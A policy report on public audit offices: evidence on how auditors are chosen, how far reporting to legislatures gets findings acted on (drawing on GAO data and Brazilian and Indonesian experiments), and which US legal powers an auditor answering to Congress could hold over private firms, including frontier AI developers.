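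| Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year only | It depends on re-checks to measure accuracy | Some: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began |

Every auditor under the new rules became eligible for bonuses at the start of the second year, so the evidence on bonuses is not experimental. The estimate is sound only if nothing else changed for those auditors then. The evidence on re-checks is weaker still. Even so, both results suggest that some of the improvement came from checking the auditors' work, which a country could do whoever appointed them.

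The bundling is the experiment's main weakness as evidence about selection. The experiment also lasted only two years and dealt with physical quantities that a second team could measure again. Re-checking a judgement that a ministry managed a programme badly would be much harder. Unlike most studies of auditor selection, however, the experiment looked at audits of private companies.

### Why comparisons between countries find so little

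The Brazilian, Italian and Indian studies each compare auditors within one legal system, but testing a national rule directly requires comparing countries. *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?* (Blume and Voigt, 2011), the article mentioned earlier, compared up to 40 countries and found no clear effect of an audit office's independence. Their 2007 working paper on the same question, *Supreme Audit Institutions: Supremely Superfluous?*, drew on two surveys, one by INTOSAI in the early 1990s and one by the OECD and the World Bank in 2003.

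This result is only weak evidence that independence is useless. With 40 countries, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.31 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a modest effect could easily go undetected. An auditor's influence on something as broad as national productivity is likely to be modest at best.

A larger sample would help with that problem, and the World Bank's 2021 index of audit office independence covers 118 countries, almost three times as many. But countries do not adopt audit laws at random. Politicians with little to hide may readily accept a strong auditor, which would make the law look more effective than it is. A government with a serious corruption problem may adopt the same law because foreign lenders insist, which would make the law look useless or even harmful. Researchers can adjust for income or legal tradition, but they would find it very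 hard to adjust for how honest a country's politicians were before the law passed.

Comparing regions within one country removes only some of these differences. Hidalgo and colleagues class a 2010 article by Schelker and Eichenberger on auditors and fiscal policy as a cross-sectional study, one that compares different places instead of following a change. They warn that unmeasured differences may distort the results of such studies.

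Surveys of the law can also misreport who chooses the auditor. A researcher who read the Italian rules before 2012 would have recorded that an elected council chose the auditor, when in practice the mayor did. If written rules differ from practice in many countries, a study that relies on them will put strong and weak auditors in the same category and understate any real effect.

### Independence in law and in practice

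According to OECD/IDI, legal protections for audit offices have improved in many areas, but the 2023 survey of these offices recorded a decline in independence for the third time in a row. The survey relies largely on the offices' own answers, so the reported decline might partly reflect a greater willingness to complain. But the offices have no obvious reason to exaggerate more in each round, and the dismissals and budget disputes of recent years also suggest a decline.

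OECD/IDI found that 58% of the strengthening factors named by audit offices were informal. This percentage doesn't measure how much each factor mattered, and a single formal rule, such as a ban on dismissal without cause, could matter more than several informal ones.

Brazil's audit courts provide stronger evidence of the gap between law and practice, because the lottery lets researchers see how the auditors behaved. Councillors are very well protected by law, with security until retirement, an independent budget and their own staff. The law also requires a spotless reputation and more than ten years of relevant experience, but politicians interpret those requirements loosely, and former journalists, doctors and dentists have served. Hidalgo and colleagues cite a 2014 report by the campaign group Transparency Brazil, which found that 60% of councillors had previously held elected office,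 another 17% were relatives of politicians, and 20% had faced criminal charges or been convicted.

The party bias appeared despite all these protections. A country that adopted Brazil's tenure rules would probably score well on a formal measure of independence, but its auditors could still be four percentage points less likely to reject a mayor's accounts if the mayor came from a party they favored.

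A good reputation gives an audit office some informal protection. OECD/IDI argue that attacking an office people trust does politicians more political harm, and that attempts to weaken an office often begin with efforts to discredit it. Vought's attacks on the GAO fit that description, but so would an accurate complaint about a biased auditor, which is what Magyar says he is making in Hungary. Outsiders need evidence about the audits themselves to distinguish an accurate complaint from an attempt to weaken the office, and the Brazilian lottery is one of the few arrangements that produce it.

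### Auditors chosen by a legislature

Of the three studies within a single country, only the Brazilian one includes auditors whom a legislature actually chose, and its main results group them with auditors the governor chose freely. The legislature chose 37 of the 57 people in that group, so its appointees probably account for some of the bias. But they could be somewhat stricter or more lenient than the governor's appointees, and the combined average would not show the difference.

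Separate figures would help, but we would still learn little from them about a legislature that stands up to the executive. Brazilian governors usually build a majority in the state assembly by giving allied parties important posts. The assembly approves councillors by simple majority, and candidates from minority parties rarely win. In theory, an auditor who owes the job to legislators should be tough on an executive from a rival party and lenient with one from the legislators' own party. The Brazilian study cannot test this prediction because it looks at how councillors treated mayors. State legislators have a particular reason to want lenient auditors, since they depend on friendly mayors to bring in votes. Members of a national parliament may have less reason to protect a minister, especially if they belong to the opposition.

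Italy before 2012 is a better guide to what happens when the executive controls the body that appoints the auditor. The council voted on the auditor, but the mayor made the decision, and Vannutelli estimates that this hurt the budget. This strengthens the objection that a government with a disciplined majority can control an appointment made by parliament. It does not show that the British arrangement fails in the same way, because no opposition councillor in Italy had a veto like the one held by the chair of the Public Accounts Committee. None of the three studies tests such a veto, a two-thirds rule, or public votes like Paraguay's.

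Taken together, the studies tend to support keeping all politicians out of the choice of auditor, and a lottery is the most thorough way to do that. Italy could use one because it had more than 150,000 registered accountants and thousands of posts to fill. A country needs only one auditor general, and choosing that person by lottery would mean giving up the chance to select the best candidate. Italy itself partly abandoned the system in December 2019, when its large municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit boards.

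Even if politicians choose the head of a national audit office, the head could assign audits to staff by lottery. The office could also pay outsiders to repeat a sample of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Neither measure would stop a partisan head from rewriting a report at the last stage, but the staff's original draft would show what the head had changed.

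## Does reporting to a legislature get problems corrected?

A well-chosen auditor may report more honestly, but somebody still has to act on the findings before a problem is corrected. The US government insures its employees' families, including some relatives who are not eligible. GAO recommended that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the scheme, find and remove them. In July 2025 Congress passed a law requiring OPM to do so. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 listed that law among the year's legislative impacts, with an estimated saving of about $2 billion over ten years. As of March 2026 OPM had not finished the work, according to a GAO report on open recommendations.

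Legislators read this finding, agreed with it and passed a law, which is a good result by the usual standards. Many other findings make no progress past a much earlier stage.

### From tabling to follow-up

A report first has to be presented to the legislature, a step called tabling. Canada requires this within 15 sitting days. Ministers have no say over any particular report under this rule, but they have considerable influence over when the House sits. The House of Commons did not sit between mid-December 2024 and 26 May 2025, because the winter break was followed by a suspension of Parliament and then an election. A report that arrived in January could lawfully have waited until June.

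Tabling a report usually makes it public, but some findings are never tabled. GAO briefs the defence committees orally on highly classified aircraft, missile and space programmes, and it credits its assessment of one of them with saving about $4 billion. Legislators can act on these briefings, but nobody outside the room can check the findings or complain if legislators ignore them.

The next step is a hearing, where officials have to explain themselves, but most reports do not lead to one in which an official must answer the auditor's findings point by point. GAO's senior staff testified 46 times in fiscal 2025, about half the target of 90, and the office issued 671 reports and other products that year. The four-year average fell from 88 in 2020 to 59 in 2025, which GAO attributes partly to committees holding fewer hearings. These counts somewhat understate GAO's influence, because members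 and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings.

Other legislatures may do worse. In the Inter-Parliamentary Union survey mentioned earlier, only 66% of parliaments had clear procedures for reviewing audit reports. IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2020* cited the survey six years ago, so the figure may be out of date. It also shows only whether a procedure exists, not whether committees have time to use it.

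The government then has to reply. In Canada a committee can require an answer to its report within 120 days. Kenya's constitution gives the auditor-general six months after the end of the financial year to report, and Parliament three months to debate the report and take "appropriate action". Under the Public Audit Act of 2015, the responsible official then has three months to carry out Parliament's recommendations or explain in writing why not. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, a bad payment made in the first month of the financial year can be almost two years old when the last one passes. The constitution sets no penalty for a Parliament that misses its deadline, and a late debate delays the official's response.

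A department can also reply on time without taking a position, which is harder for a committee to challenge than a refusal. In November 2026 GAO published an audit of how well federal websites and software serve people with disabilities, and it recommended changes at two departments. The departments neither agreed nor disagreed, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026).

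Follow-up is the last step, and it takes the longest and attracts the least attention. Interviewees told OECD/IDI that it is sometimes unclear who is responsible for a recommendation, that progress reports are uneven and that deadlines are vague. Georgia's audit office runs an online system where audited bodies enter their action plans and upload evidence, and Parliament can access it directly. Colombian law requires an audited body to write an improvement plan that assigns responsibilities and sets dates. The body's internal control office checks the evidence before the national auditor does.

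Such systems make it harder to forget a recommendation, but they can encourage people to upload documents instead of solving the problem. They also carry a risk for the auditor. OECD/IDI warn that when follow-up is weak, others begin to expect the audit office to help with implementation. An auditor who helped design a remedy will find it awkward to report later that it failed.

### What a 77% implementation rate means

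For fiscal 2025, GAO reported that agencies and Congress had implemented 77% of its past recommendations, just short of its 80% target. The figure for the year before was 70%, but the two are not comparable because GAO now allows five years for implementation instead of four. GAO says it made the change because problems increasingly involve several agencies and take longer to fix, which is reasonable. GAO has traditionally calculated the rate from the recommendations it made in one past year. If it still does, both figures describe the recommendations of fiscal 2020, and the rise shows only that agencies and Congress implemented more of them in the extra year.

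Rates also vary a lot between audited bodies. The office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, had implemented 76 of the 139 recommendations it had received since 2011, or 55%, according to GAO's *Director of National Intelligence* (September 2026). Some of those recommendations were recent, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 77% either. But a rate this low over fifteen years suggests that the office is slower than most.

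An agency can implement every recommendation about a problem without solving it. Since 1990 GAO has kept a list of government activities at high risk of waste, fraud or mismanagement, and it has removed 29 areas after sufficient progress. But the June 2026 list in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* still includes five areas from 1990: weapons buying, tax enforcement, Medicare, and contract management at both NASA and the Department of Energy. Three decades of audits and hearings have presumably improved all five, but not enough for GAO to remove them.

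Agencies would also have fixed some problems without an audit. In the website audit, GAO's staff posed as members of the public and reported faults to federal agencies. Of 23 agencies, 14 had fixed the fault by May 2026 and nine had not. The 14 acted without a hearing, a published report or an auditor's name on the complaint, but a plain implementation rate would count fixes like these as results of the auditor's work. A broken web form is much easier to repair than a weapons programme, so subtracting this repair rate from the implementation rate would not show how much the auditor achieved.

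### When Congress is the one that has to act

Some of GAO's recommendations go to Congress itself, usually because the remedy requires a new law. GAO has made more than 1,150 of these since 2000, and nearly 80% have moved forward through legislation or other developments, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Billions of Savings on the Vine for Congress*. That looks about as good as the agencies' record, but Congress is acting very slowly on the remaining 277. It fully dealt with 11 in the year to May 2026, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 25 years, even if GAO made no new recommendations to Congress. One of the 11 dated from January 2008, and Congress settled it with a law passed in July 2025.

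The most valuable open recommendation concerns Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, which pays more for some services in a hospital's outpatient department than in a doctor's office. GAO suggested equal rates in a 2016 report. Congress's budget office estimates that this would save $156.9 billion over ten years, most of which hospitals would presumably lose. Legislators already understand this, and reporting to them can do little about a finding they would rather avoid.

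A committee may require a ministry to explain why it ignored the auditor, but Congress does not hold hearings on its own failure to act. Members have introduced bills that would fully or partly address 103 of the 277 recommendations, though introducing a bill is the easiest step a member can take.

### How GAO counts its savings

GAO claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal 2025, about $68 for every dollar spent on it, and $62.5 billion for 2026. It counts a benefit only after an agency or Congress has acted. Staff must document a cause-and-effect link between GAO's work and the benefit, subtract the cost of the change, and generally claim no more than five years of effects from one action. Most estimates come from outside GAO, typically from the agency that acted, a congressional committee or the Congressional Budget Office.

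These rules prevent the crudest kinds of exaggeration, but it is still hard to decide what would have happened without the audit. The table shows some of the larger claims from the 2025 report, GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2026 and its accompanying summary. GAO does not state the assumptions in the right-hand column, which follow from its descriptions of the savings.

| Claimed saving | Amount | What has to be true for GAO to deserve full credit |
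|---|---|---|
| An agency rejected ineligible or fraudulent applications for pandemic business loans (2025) | $16.6 billion | The agency would not otherwise have tightened its checks |
| Congress withdrew loan funding beyond the Department of Energy's projected use (2026) | $10.1 billion | The department would have used funding that it was not expected to need |
| Tax officials screened out suspicious claims for pandemic employment credits (2026) | $5.1 billion | They would otherwise have paid those claims |
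| Congress cut defence budget requests after GAO found unused funds (2025) | $2 billion | Nobody else's arguments mattered, though GAO says Congress relied only "partly" on its analysis |
| Congress did not fund a seventh Navy frigate while the first six were badly delayed (2025) | $1 billion | Congress would otherwise have paid for the ship, and will not simply buy it later |

The Energy Department claim looks the weakest. If the department was not going to lend the money, cancelling its permission to do so may have saved much less than $10.1 billion. The frigate claim is stronger, because GAO sent congressional staff an assessment of that particular purchase before Congress decided. Even so, legislators might have decided against a seventh ship without GAO's advice, because they could see that the first six were late.

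The four largest savings in 2026 account for $36.4 billion, or 58% of the year's total. If GAO deserved only half the credit for them, the total would fall to about $44 billion.

The total may also be too low. The five-year limit leaves out later savings, and GAO does not put a dollar value on improvements such as safer infrastructure. It recorded 1,295 such improvements in 2025, nearly half of them in public safety and security. The total also counts only completed actions, so it misses any waste that officials avoided because they expected an audit. If this deterrent effect is large, it could be the most valuable part of an auditor's work.

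GAO estimated that implementing all 5,767 of its recommendations open in October 2025 could save $132 billion to $251 billion, based on a simulation that drew on the results of more than 38,000 closed recommendations. By the same method, raising the share implemented each year by ten percentage points would add between $637 million and $11 billion, a range whose top is about 17 times its bottom. GAO keeps recommendations and benefits in separate databases, built for different purposes, and says it cannot always match one to the other. It therefore seems unwise to rely heavily on the claim that a dollar spent on auditing returns $68, and especially unwise to assume that an additional dollar would return as much.

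### Audits that legislators ask for

Members of Congress decide most of what GAO examines. In fiscal 2025 the office spent 96% of its audit resources on work Congress requested or required by law, and 4% on work the comptroller general chose. The British auditor, by contrast, may turn down a committee's request.

Reports are less likely to go unread when committees request them. A committee that asked a question probably wants the answer, and it can ask early enough to use the answer in a decision. Requests also spread the auditor's attention across the legislature. In 2025, they came from 90% of the full committees in Congress.

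The danger is that legislators will use the auditor to look for trouble in places that suit them. In March 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked GAO to review fraud in federal programmes that states administer. In the committee's announcement, *GAO Report Affirms Oversight Committee Bills to Combat Fraud*, Comer said the first report confirmed the value of the committee's anti-fraud bills, and he criticised Minnesota's Democratic governor, Tim Walz. The announcement also quotes GAO's estimate that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. That estimate covers every federal programme, not just those that states administer, and it rests on data from 2018 to 2022, which include emergency pandemic spending.

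A chair who can pick the subject of an audit and announce the result has a lot of influence over what the public hears, even if the report is entirely accurate. That does not make the audit itself partisan. Fraud in state-run programmes is a reasonable thing to investigate, and the committee's senior Democrat co-sponsored one of the bills.

GAO's defence is to publish its order of priority. Its Congressional Protocols put mandates first (work required by laws, resolutions, and committee or House-Senate conference reports), then requests from congressional and committee leaders, then requests from individual members. The 2004 protocols explicitly included a committee's senior minority member in the second group, along with its chair. GAO (2017) replaced that edition, partly in response to comments from members and their staff.

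The ranking protects the minority's leaders better than its ordinary members. A majority has more control over what goes into laws and committee reports, so it has more chances to create mandates, which take priority over everything else. When staff are short, members whose requests rank lowest may get nothing. GAO's budget request for 2027 would cut almost 150 full-time posts, which would make the ranking matter more.

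Joint requests are a partial answer. Six senators from both parties, including the Republican Chuck Grassley and the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders, asked for the audit of website accessibility, so it would be hard to call the result an attack by either side. However, requiring joint requests would let each party block audits of its friends. An auditor also needs enough uncommitted time to examine things that neither party wants examined, and 4% of GAO's resources is not much for that.

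### Voters, courts and village roads

People outside the legislature can also act on an audit. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. It published the main findings online, gave them to the media, and sent the full reports to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the municipal council.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to study how voters responded to the audits. In 373 municipalities where a first-term mayor could stand again in October 2004, they compared mayors whose audits came out before the election with those whose audits came out afterwards. Chance decided the order, so mayors with the same number of recorded acts of corruption should otherwise be similar across the two groups.

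Being audited before the election made little difference to mayors' chances of re-election on average, because voters punished some mayors and rewarded others. Publication lowered the chance by about 7 percentage points for a mayor with two violations, and by about 11 points if there was a local radio station. The chance rose by about 17 points for a mayor in a place with a radio station if the auditors found no corruption. Publishing a report online therefore seems to do little unless somebody local passes on the news.

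Voting out a corrupt mayor doesn't necessarily make the next one honest. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) examines whether audits reduce later corruption. The lottery selected some municipalities more than once, so the researchers could compare places that had been audited before with places being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action, such as a conviction or a police raid, about 20% more likely.

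The researchers then used a statistical model of politicians' choices and concluded that most of the reduction came from mayors' fear of consequences other than losing office, mainly legal ones. The 8% figure comes fairly directly from the lottery, but this explanation deserves less confidence because it depends on the model's assumptions about what mayors want and expect.

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested whether the threat of an audit works better than scrutiny by local people. The experiment covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken had a random group of villages told in advance that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting. In other randomly chosen villages, organisers handed out hundreds of invitations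 to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending, some with anonymous comment forms.

Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyed local prices and wages to work out what each road should have cost. The gap between that figure and the official accounts was counted as missing money. Where audits were certain, it fell by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%. The invitations and comment forms had little effect on average. They reduced missing wages, which villagers could notice in their own pay, but had no clear effect on missing materials. However, the threat of an audit also led to project officials' relatives getting more of the jobs.

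These are much stronger tests than GAO's savings figures, because they compare groups formed by chance. But none of them tests the effect of a legislative hearing, and both countries' auditors worked for the national executive. The results therefore suggest that an audit can reduce theft without any legislature taking the lead. They are not evidence that a government can safely audit itself, because the auditors were checking mayors and village heads, not the ministers above them.

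### Matching the finding to the reader

Reporting to a legislature seems to work best when legislators can fix the problem through a decision they must soon make anyway. Congress received the findings on the frigate and the unused defence money while it was writing a budget, and it could act by approving less money. It has not made the Medicare change in a decade because it would have to start the process itself and upset the hospitals. Legislators also need a reason to act even when their own party runs the ministry, so who chairs the committee matters as much after the report as during the auditor's appointment. Somebody also has to keep following up for years, since even the 77% rate allows five years for action.

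Publishing audit findings has more effect when voters can blame one person and will soon have the chance to vote that person out, as with a Brazilian mayor running for a second term. It is harder for voters to assign blame for a national procurement failure that began under one government and grew under the next, and few voters will choose a party because of its record on contract management.

Where officials are stealing, the Brazilian evidence favours prosecutors over both, provided they are free to bring cases against people in power. Prosecutors can do little about ordinary bad management, which is usually legal. Most of GAO's recommendations concern problems of that kind, and for these a committee that holds hearings and controls the budget is probably the best body to report to.

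An audit office can report to more than one of these readers. Brazil sent its reports to councillors, prosecutors and the public, so no single recipient could suppress them. The main drawback is that early publication can warn suspects before investigators reach the files, so an auditor who finds signs of a crime may have good reason to show that part to prosecutors first.

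## Can a legislature's auditor examine private companies, and with what powers?

A private company has no general duty to show its records to a legislature's auditor, so most audit offices gain access through their power to trace public money. A legislature can also pass a law giving its auditor access to company records where no public money is involved, as the US Congress did with energy companies in the 1970s. US Supreme Court rulings, most recently in June 2026, allow an auditor who answers to Congress to investigate companies and publish the findings, but probably not to penalize companies for wrongdoing.

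### Access that follows public money

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the comptroller general subpoena a private company's records only if another law, or the company's agreement, already gives the GAO access to them. If the company refuses, the GAO has to sue in a federal district court, which can punish further refusal as contempt. The GAO may not subpoena records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence.

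An auditor usually gets access to a government supplier's records through a clause in the contract. In 1973 the drug company Merck agreed to supply two federal agencies under four fixed-price contracts, at prices based on its ordinary catalogue. Each contract let the comptroller general examine "directly pertinent" records. When the GAO asked for Merck's cost records the following year, Merck went to court.

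In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the GAO could examine records of the direct costs of making the drugs, such as materials, labour and delivery, but not records of research and development, marketing or administrative costs, unless Merck had allocated those costs to the contracts. The law included the word "directly" because a congressman had wanted to limit "snooping". The government objected that indirect costs made up so much of the total in this industry that nobody could judge the price without them. The Court replied that Congress had accepted that drawback and could change the law.

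The same line would cause problems for an audit of an AI developer. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency at its list price, the GAO could probably check what it cost to run the model for that agency. But the records a safety auditor would most want, which show how the developer trained and tested the model, would probably count as research and development.

The US comptroller general has broader access in some programmes. When auditing programmes under the Social Security Act, which include Medicare, the comptroller general can subpoena "any person" for relevant records, according to the Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpenas by Comptroller General*. The power covers many private hospitals and insurers, but only for their part in those programmes.

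Australia has a more general rule. Since 2011 its Auditor-General Act has allowed performance audits of "Commonwealth partners", which include private bodies that receive federal money for a federal purpose, and their subcontractors. The auditor can require documents and answers under oath, but may assess the partner's operations only as far as they relate to that purpose. Under the act, the attorney-general, a government minister, can keep material out of a public report on several grounds, including unfair harm to a company's commercial interests. In 2018 the attorney-general used this power on an audit of armoured vehicles bought from Thales, a defence company that had gone to court over the report.

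India's Supreme Court extended the principle to money that private companies pay the state. Telecom companies give the state a share of their revenue in return for licences and the use of radio spectrum. When India's Comptroller and Auditor General asked for their accounts, the companies argued that the office could audit only public bodies. In April 2014 the court ruled against them in *Association of Unified Telecom Service Providers of India v. Union of India*. It reasoned that the auditor could not tell whether the state had received its full share without seeing the companies' revenue records. Government rules had also required the companies to keep such records available.

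The Indian ruling could matter for AI if a government took a share of a developer's revenue, perhaps in return for leasing it public land or computing power. But the ruling only allowed the auditor to check receipts, and did not make the office the companies' general auditor. A similar power over an AI developer would let an auditor verify the developer's payments to the state, but not examine whether its model could help to build a weapon.

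### Access without public money

If a company neither receives public money nor owes any, the auditor needs a statute with some other legal basis. In the United States, this would normally be Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, together with its power to compel information it needs for making laws. A legislature needs some means of compulsion because, as the Supreme Court said in 1976, quoting an earlier ruling, "mere requests for such information often are unavailing".

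Congress has already passed one such statute. During the energy crisis of the 1970s the government depended on companies for figures on oil and gas, and many legislators doubted those figures. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 let the GAO check them at the source. The U.S. Code's *Verification examinations* (2021) lists three kinds of company whose books the comptroller general may examine:

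- any company that has to submit energy information to certain federal agencies
- energy producers, processors and distributors (except retailers) that have given a federal agency such information, even voluntarily, if an agency has used it
- oil companies that produce, refine and market petroleum, for their financial information

The GAO may examine these companies even if they have received no public money. It may start an examination itself, and must carry one out if a congressional committee responsible for energy requests it.

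The powers are much stronger than those the GAO has over an ordinary contractor. The U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of Comptroller General* (2021) lets the office summon witnesses, demand written answers under oath, enter business premises at reasonable times, copy records and take samples of fuel stocks. A company could probably insist on a warrant before letting inspectors in, because in 1978 the Supreme Court required one for most workplace safety inspections. But the GAO would not have to show that anyone had misused public funds.

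The GAO used these powers. By the end of July 1978 it had requested information from 74 energy companies and audited records on site at 37, according to GAO (1978). Another summary, from that September, gives the number of companies asked as more than 100. The GAO said it collected reliable information on particular issues it was already studying. It did not check the industry's data systematically. The comptroller general told Congress that the law was an "effective statutory tool" and needed no changes, though an audit office is unlikely to say its access is too broad.

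This law is probably the closest US precedent for a legislature's auditor examining AI developers. If a law required developers to file safety test results with a federal agency, Congress could let the GAO inspect the underlying records to check that the filings were accurate. The auditor would not need to decide how safe a model ought to be, a policy question that audit offices usually avoid. The precedent fits less well on technical matters, because an inspector can measure the oil in a tank, while two competent teams may disagree about whether a test would have revealed a dangerous ability in a model.

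The energy law also limits who receives the results. If a committee requested the examination, the GAO reports to that committee, and the report and the information behind it become the committee's property. Geological information may go only to a committee of Congress if disclosing it would seriously harm its owner's competitive position. A similar rule for model weights and training methods would answer one of the developers' most reasonable objections. But it would also let a committee chair keep an embarrassing report private, and the public might never learn that the audit took place.

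Committees could also use such a power to harass companies they dislike. Another energy provision in the U.S. Code allows a subpoena only after a committee has passed a resolution explaining why the subpoena is needed and naming the people concerned. Members must therefore vote on each target, which makes harassment more visible, but a majority can also protect a company by declining to vote.

### Why Congress's auditor probably cannot enforce the law

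The 1975 act also gave the GAO's comptroller general the power to impose civil penalties on companies, though a legislature's auditor probably cannot constitutionally do so. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, a company that disobeys an order for written answers or documents can be fined up to $10,000 a day. A company that held out for a year could owe $3.65 million on one order, which a large AI developer could easily afford.

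The US Constitution gives the President executive power, the power to carry out and enforce laws. The Supreme Court has drawn three limits from this that matter for an audit office, concerning who appoints an official, whether Congress can remove that official, and whether Congress can stop the President from removing the official.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled on which powers Congress could give to officials it appointed itself. Congress had created a Federal Election Commission to run the campaign finance laws, and congressional leaders chose four of its six voting members. The Court held that members chosen by Congress could investigate and could receive and publish information, since Congress could give that work to one of its own committees. They could not make rules or enforce the law through administrative decisions or lawsuits. Those tasks required people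 appointed in the way the Constitution prescribes, usually by the President with the Senate's consent.

Defenders of the commission argued that a President running for re-election should not choose everyone who polices the election. The Court accepted that this concern was rational but said it did not justify departing from the Constitution. It added that people running against sitting members of Congress had as much reason to fear a commission that Congress controlled.

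Appointment was not the problem in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because the President nominates the comptroller general and the Senate confirms the choice. The case concerned removal. A 1985 law set falling limits on the federal deficit, and if the deficit was going to exceed a limit, the comptroller general had to calculate how much to cut from each programme. The President then had to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court struck the procedure down in four steps:

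1. Congress may not carry out the laws, so it may not control an officer who does.
2. Congress can remove the comptroller general on grounds as broad as "inefficiency", even if the President objects.
3. An officer has to obey whoever can dismiss them, so the comptroller general is subject to Congress, even if Congress never uses the power.
4. Interpreting the deficit law and deciding the cuts was carrying out the law, so the comptroller general could not do it.

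Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the third step was unrealistic, because removing the comptroller general would be harder than impeachment. The majority refused to let the answer depend on an officer's current relations with Congress. The comptroller general therefore may not enforce the law, partly because of the same removal grounds that protect the office from the President.

The court struck down the comptroller general's role even though the 1985 law called his decision a "report". Congress therefore probably couldn't get around the ruling by banning any training run that its auditor reported as unsafe. The auditor would formally only be reporting, but the report would determine what a company could do, much as the comptroller general's report determined what the President had to cut.

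### What *Slaughter* changed

For decades Congress could also protect officials who enforced the law by having the President appoint them but allowing dismissal only for cause. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). An independent commission for AI developers could have followed the same model.

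In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of the legal grounds for removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. The court said that an agency carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", so the President must be able to remove its leaders at will. It pointed to the FTC's power to make binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them.

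The dissenters thought the decision upset more than a century of practice and would cause chaos in the lower courts. Its wider effect is still uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of agencies have similar removal protections that are now legally vulnerable.

On the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Lisa Cook was the first governor a President had tried to fire in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). By five votes to four, the justices upheld the rule that the President needs cause to dismiss a governor, and held that Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing. The majority relied on the history of two national banks that Congress chartered in the country's early decades and kept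 largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far and suggests the court may look for similar early models when it considers other agencies.

An AI enforcement agency would have trouble finding an early model. The nearest one for an auditor is perhaps the Comptroller of the Treasury, a post that Congress debated in 1789. The *Slaughter* dissent cited this history in support of its position. The majority answered that James Madison had proposed a fixed term for the comptroller "unless sooner removed by the President", whereas an independent agency would need protection from such removal.

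*Slaughter* is more encouraging for an office that only informs Congress. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and cited the part of *Buckley* that allows investigation. But when it criticised the 1935 decision, it described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". The two passages are easiest to reconcile by looking at the investigation's purpose. An auditor who examines a developer so that Congress can decide whether to change the law is helping Congress. If the auditor checks whether the developer has broken an existing law, a company's lawyers could argue that the auditor is enforcing it. The court has not said where the line between helping Congress and enforcing the law lies, and the 1975 energy law comes close to it.

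The court also left open how far Congress can protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service points out that the court also did not settle whether a President may directly dismiss more junior officials whom an agency head has appointed. Congress might therefore still be able to protect an agency's chief examiner from dismissal, but the agency head could rewrite the examiner's report, and the President could dismiss a head who refused to do so.

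### Protection or enforcement

Under these cases, the United States probably has to choose between a head who can enforce the law and one who is protected from dismissal by the President. Letting only Congress dismiss a head with enforcement powers would conflict with *Bowsher*, and letting the President do so only for cause would conflict with *Slaughter*. Making impeachment the only way to remove the head might satisfy *Bowsher*, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* would still apply.

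The table applies this to five powers an office might have over a frontier AI developer, assuming Congress has granted them by law. "Decided" means that the court has ruled on the same kind of power in another field. No ruling concerns an AI developer.

| Power | Office in the legislative branch, with a head protected from the President | Office in the executive branch, with a head the President can dismiss at will |
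|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, to inform Congress (decided in *Buckley*). Less certain if the aim is to catch violations (inference) | Yes (decided) |
| Publish findings | Yes (decided in *Buckley* for election information) | Yes, but the President could dismiss the head over a report (inference from *Slaughter*) |
| License private auditors | Probably not, because a licence is a binding decision about a private firm (inference from *Buckley*) | Yes (inference from the oversight of accounting firms) |
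| Fine a developer | Almost certainly not (inference from *Buckley* and *Bowsher*) | Yes (decided), though some fines require a jury trial |
| Halt a training run | No (inference from *Bowsher*, and a strong one) | Probably, if the law clearly allows it (inference) |

The entry on fines is an inference because nobody has tested the GAO's penalty power under the energy law. In 1986 the Supreme Court mentioned that power in a footnote, along with the GAO's right to sue for the release of money the President has withheld, but did not rule on either. Much of the Senate dispute over the Ueland nomination is about that right to sue, which may be just as vulnerable to legal challenge.

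The best comparison for licensing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In 2010 the Supreme Court removed one layer of its members' protection from dismissal but let the board keep operating. A government body that licensed AI auditors would closely resemble it, so the President would probably need the power to control that body.

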